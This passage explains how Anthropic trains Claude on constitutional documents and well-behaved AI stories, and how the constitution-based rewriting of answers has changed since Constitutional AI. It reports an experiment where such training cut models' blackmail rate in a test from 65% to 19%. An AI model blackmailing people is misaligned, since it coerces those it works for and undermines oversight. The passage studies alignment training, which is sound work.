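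Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Unlike the revisions in CAI, these can contain the principles themselves. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, so they weren't only memorising the text. The transfer is still incomplete, since even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents.

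According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same post, alignment training for the Claude 4 models was mostly ordinary chat data from RLHF. Anthropic now combines constitutional documents, high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning environments, and has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude's training therefore still includes revision in a changed form, but it is less clear whether it includes critique. Claude "reviews" the conversation before rewriting the answer, but Kutasov and colleagues don't say whether it writes down its criticisms, and their appendix describes only a request to rewrite. The 2026 posts also don't say whether Anthropic still runs the original supervised stage on red-team prompts, how much of the production data Claude rewrites this way, or whether anyone checks the rewritten answers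 against the section of the constitution Claude was given.
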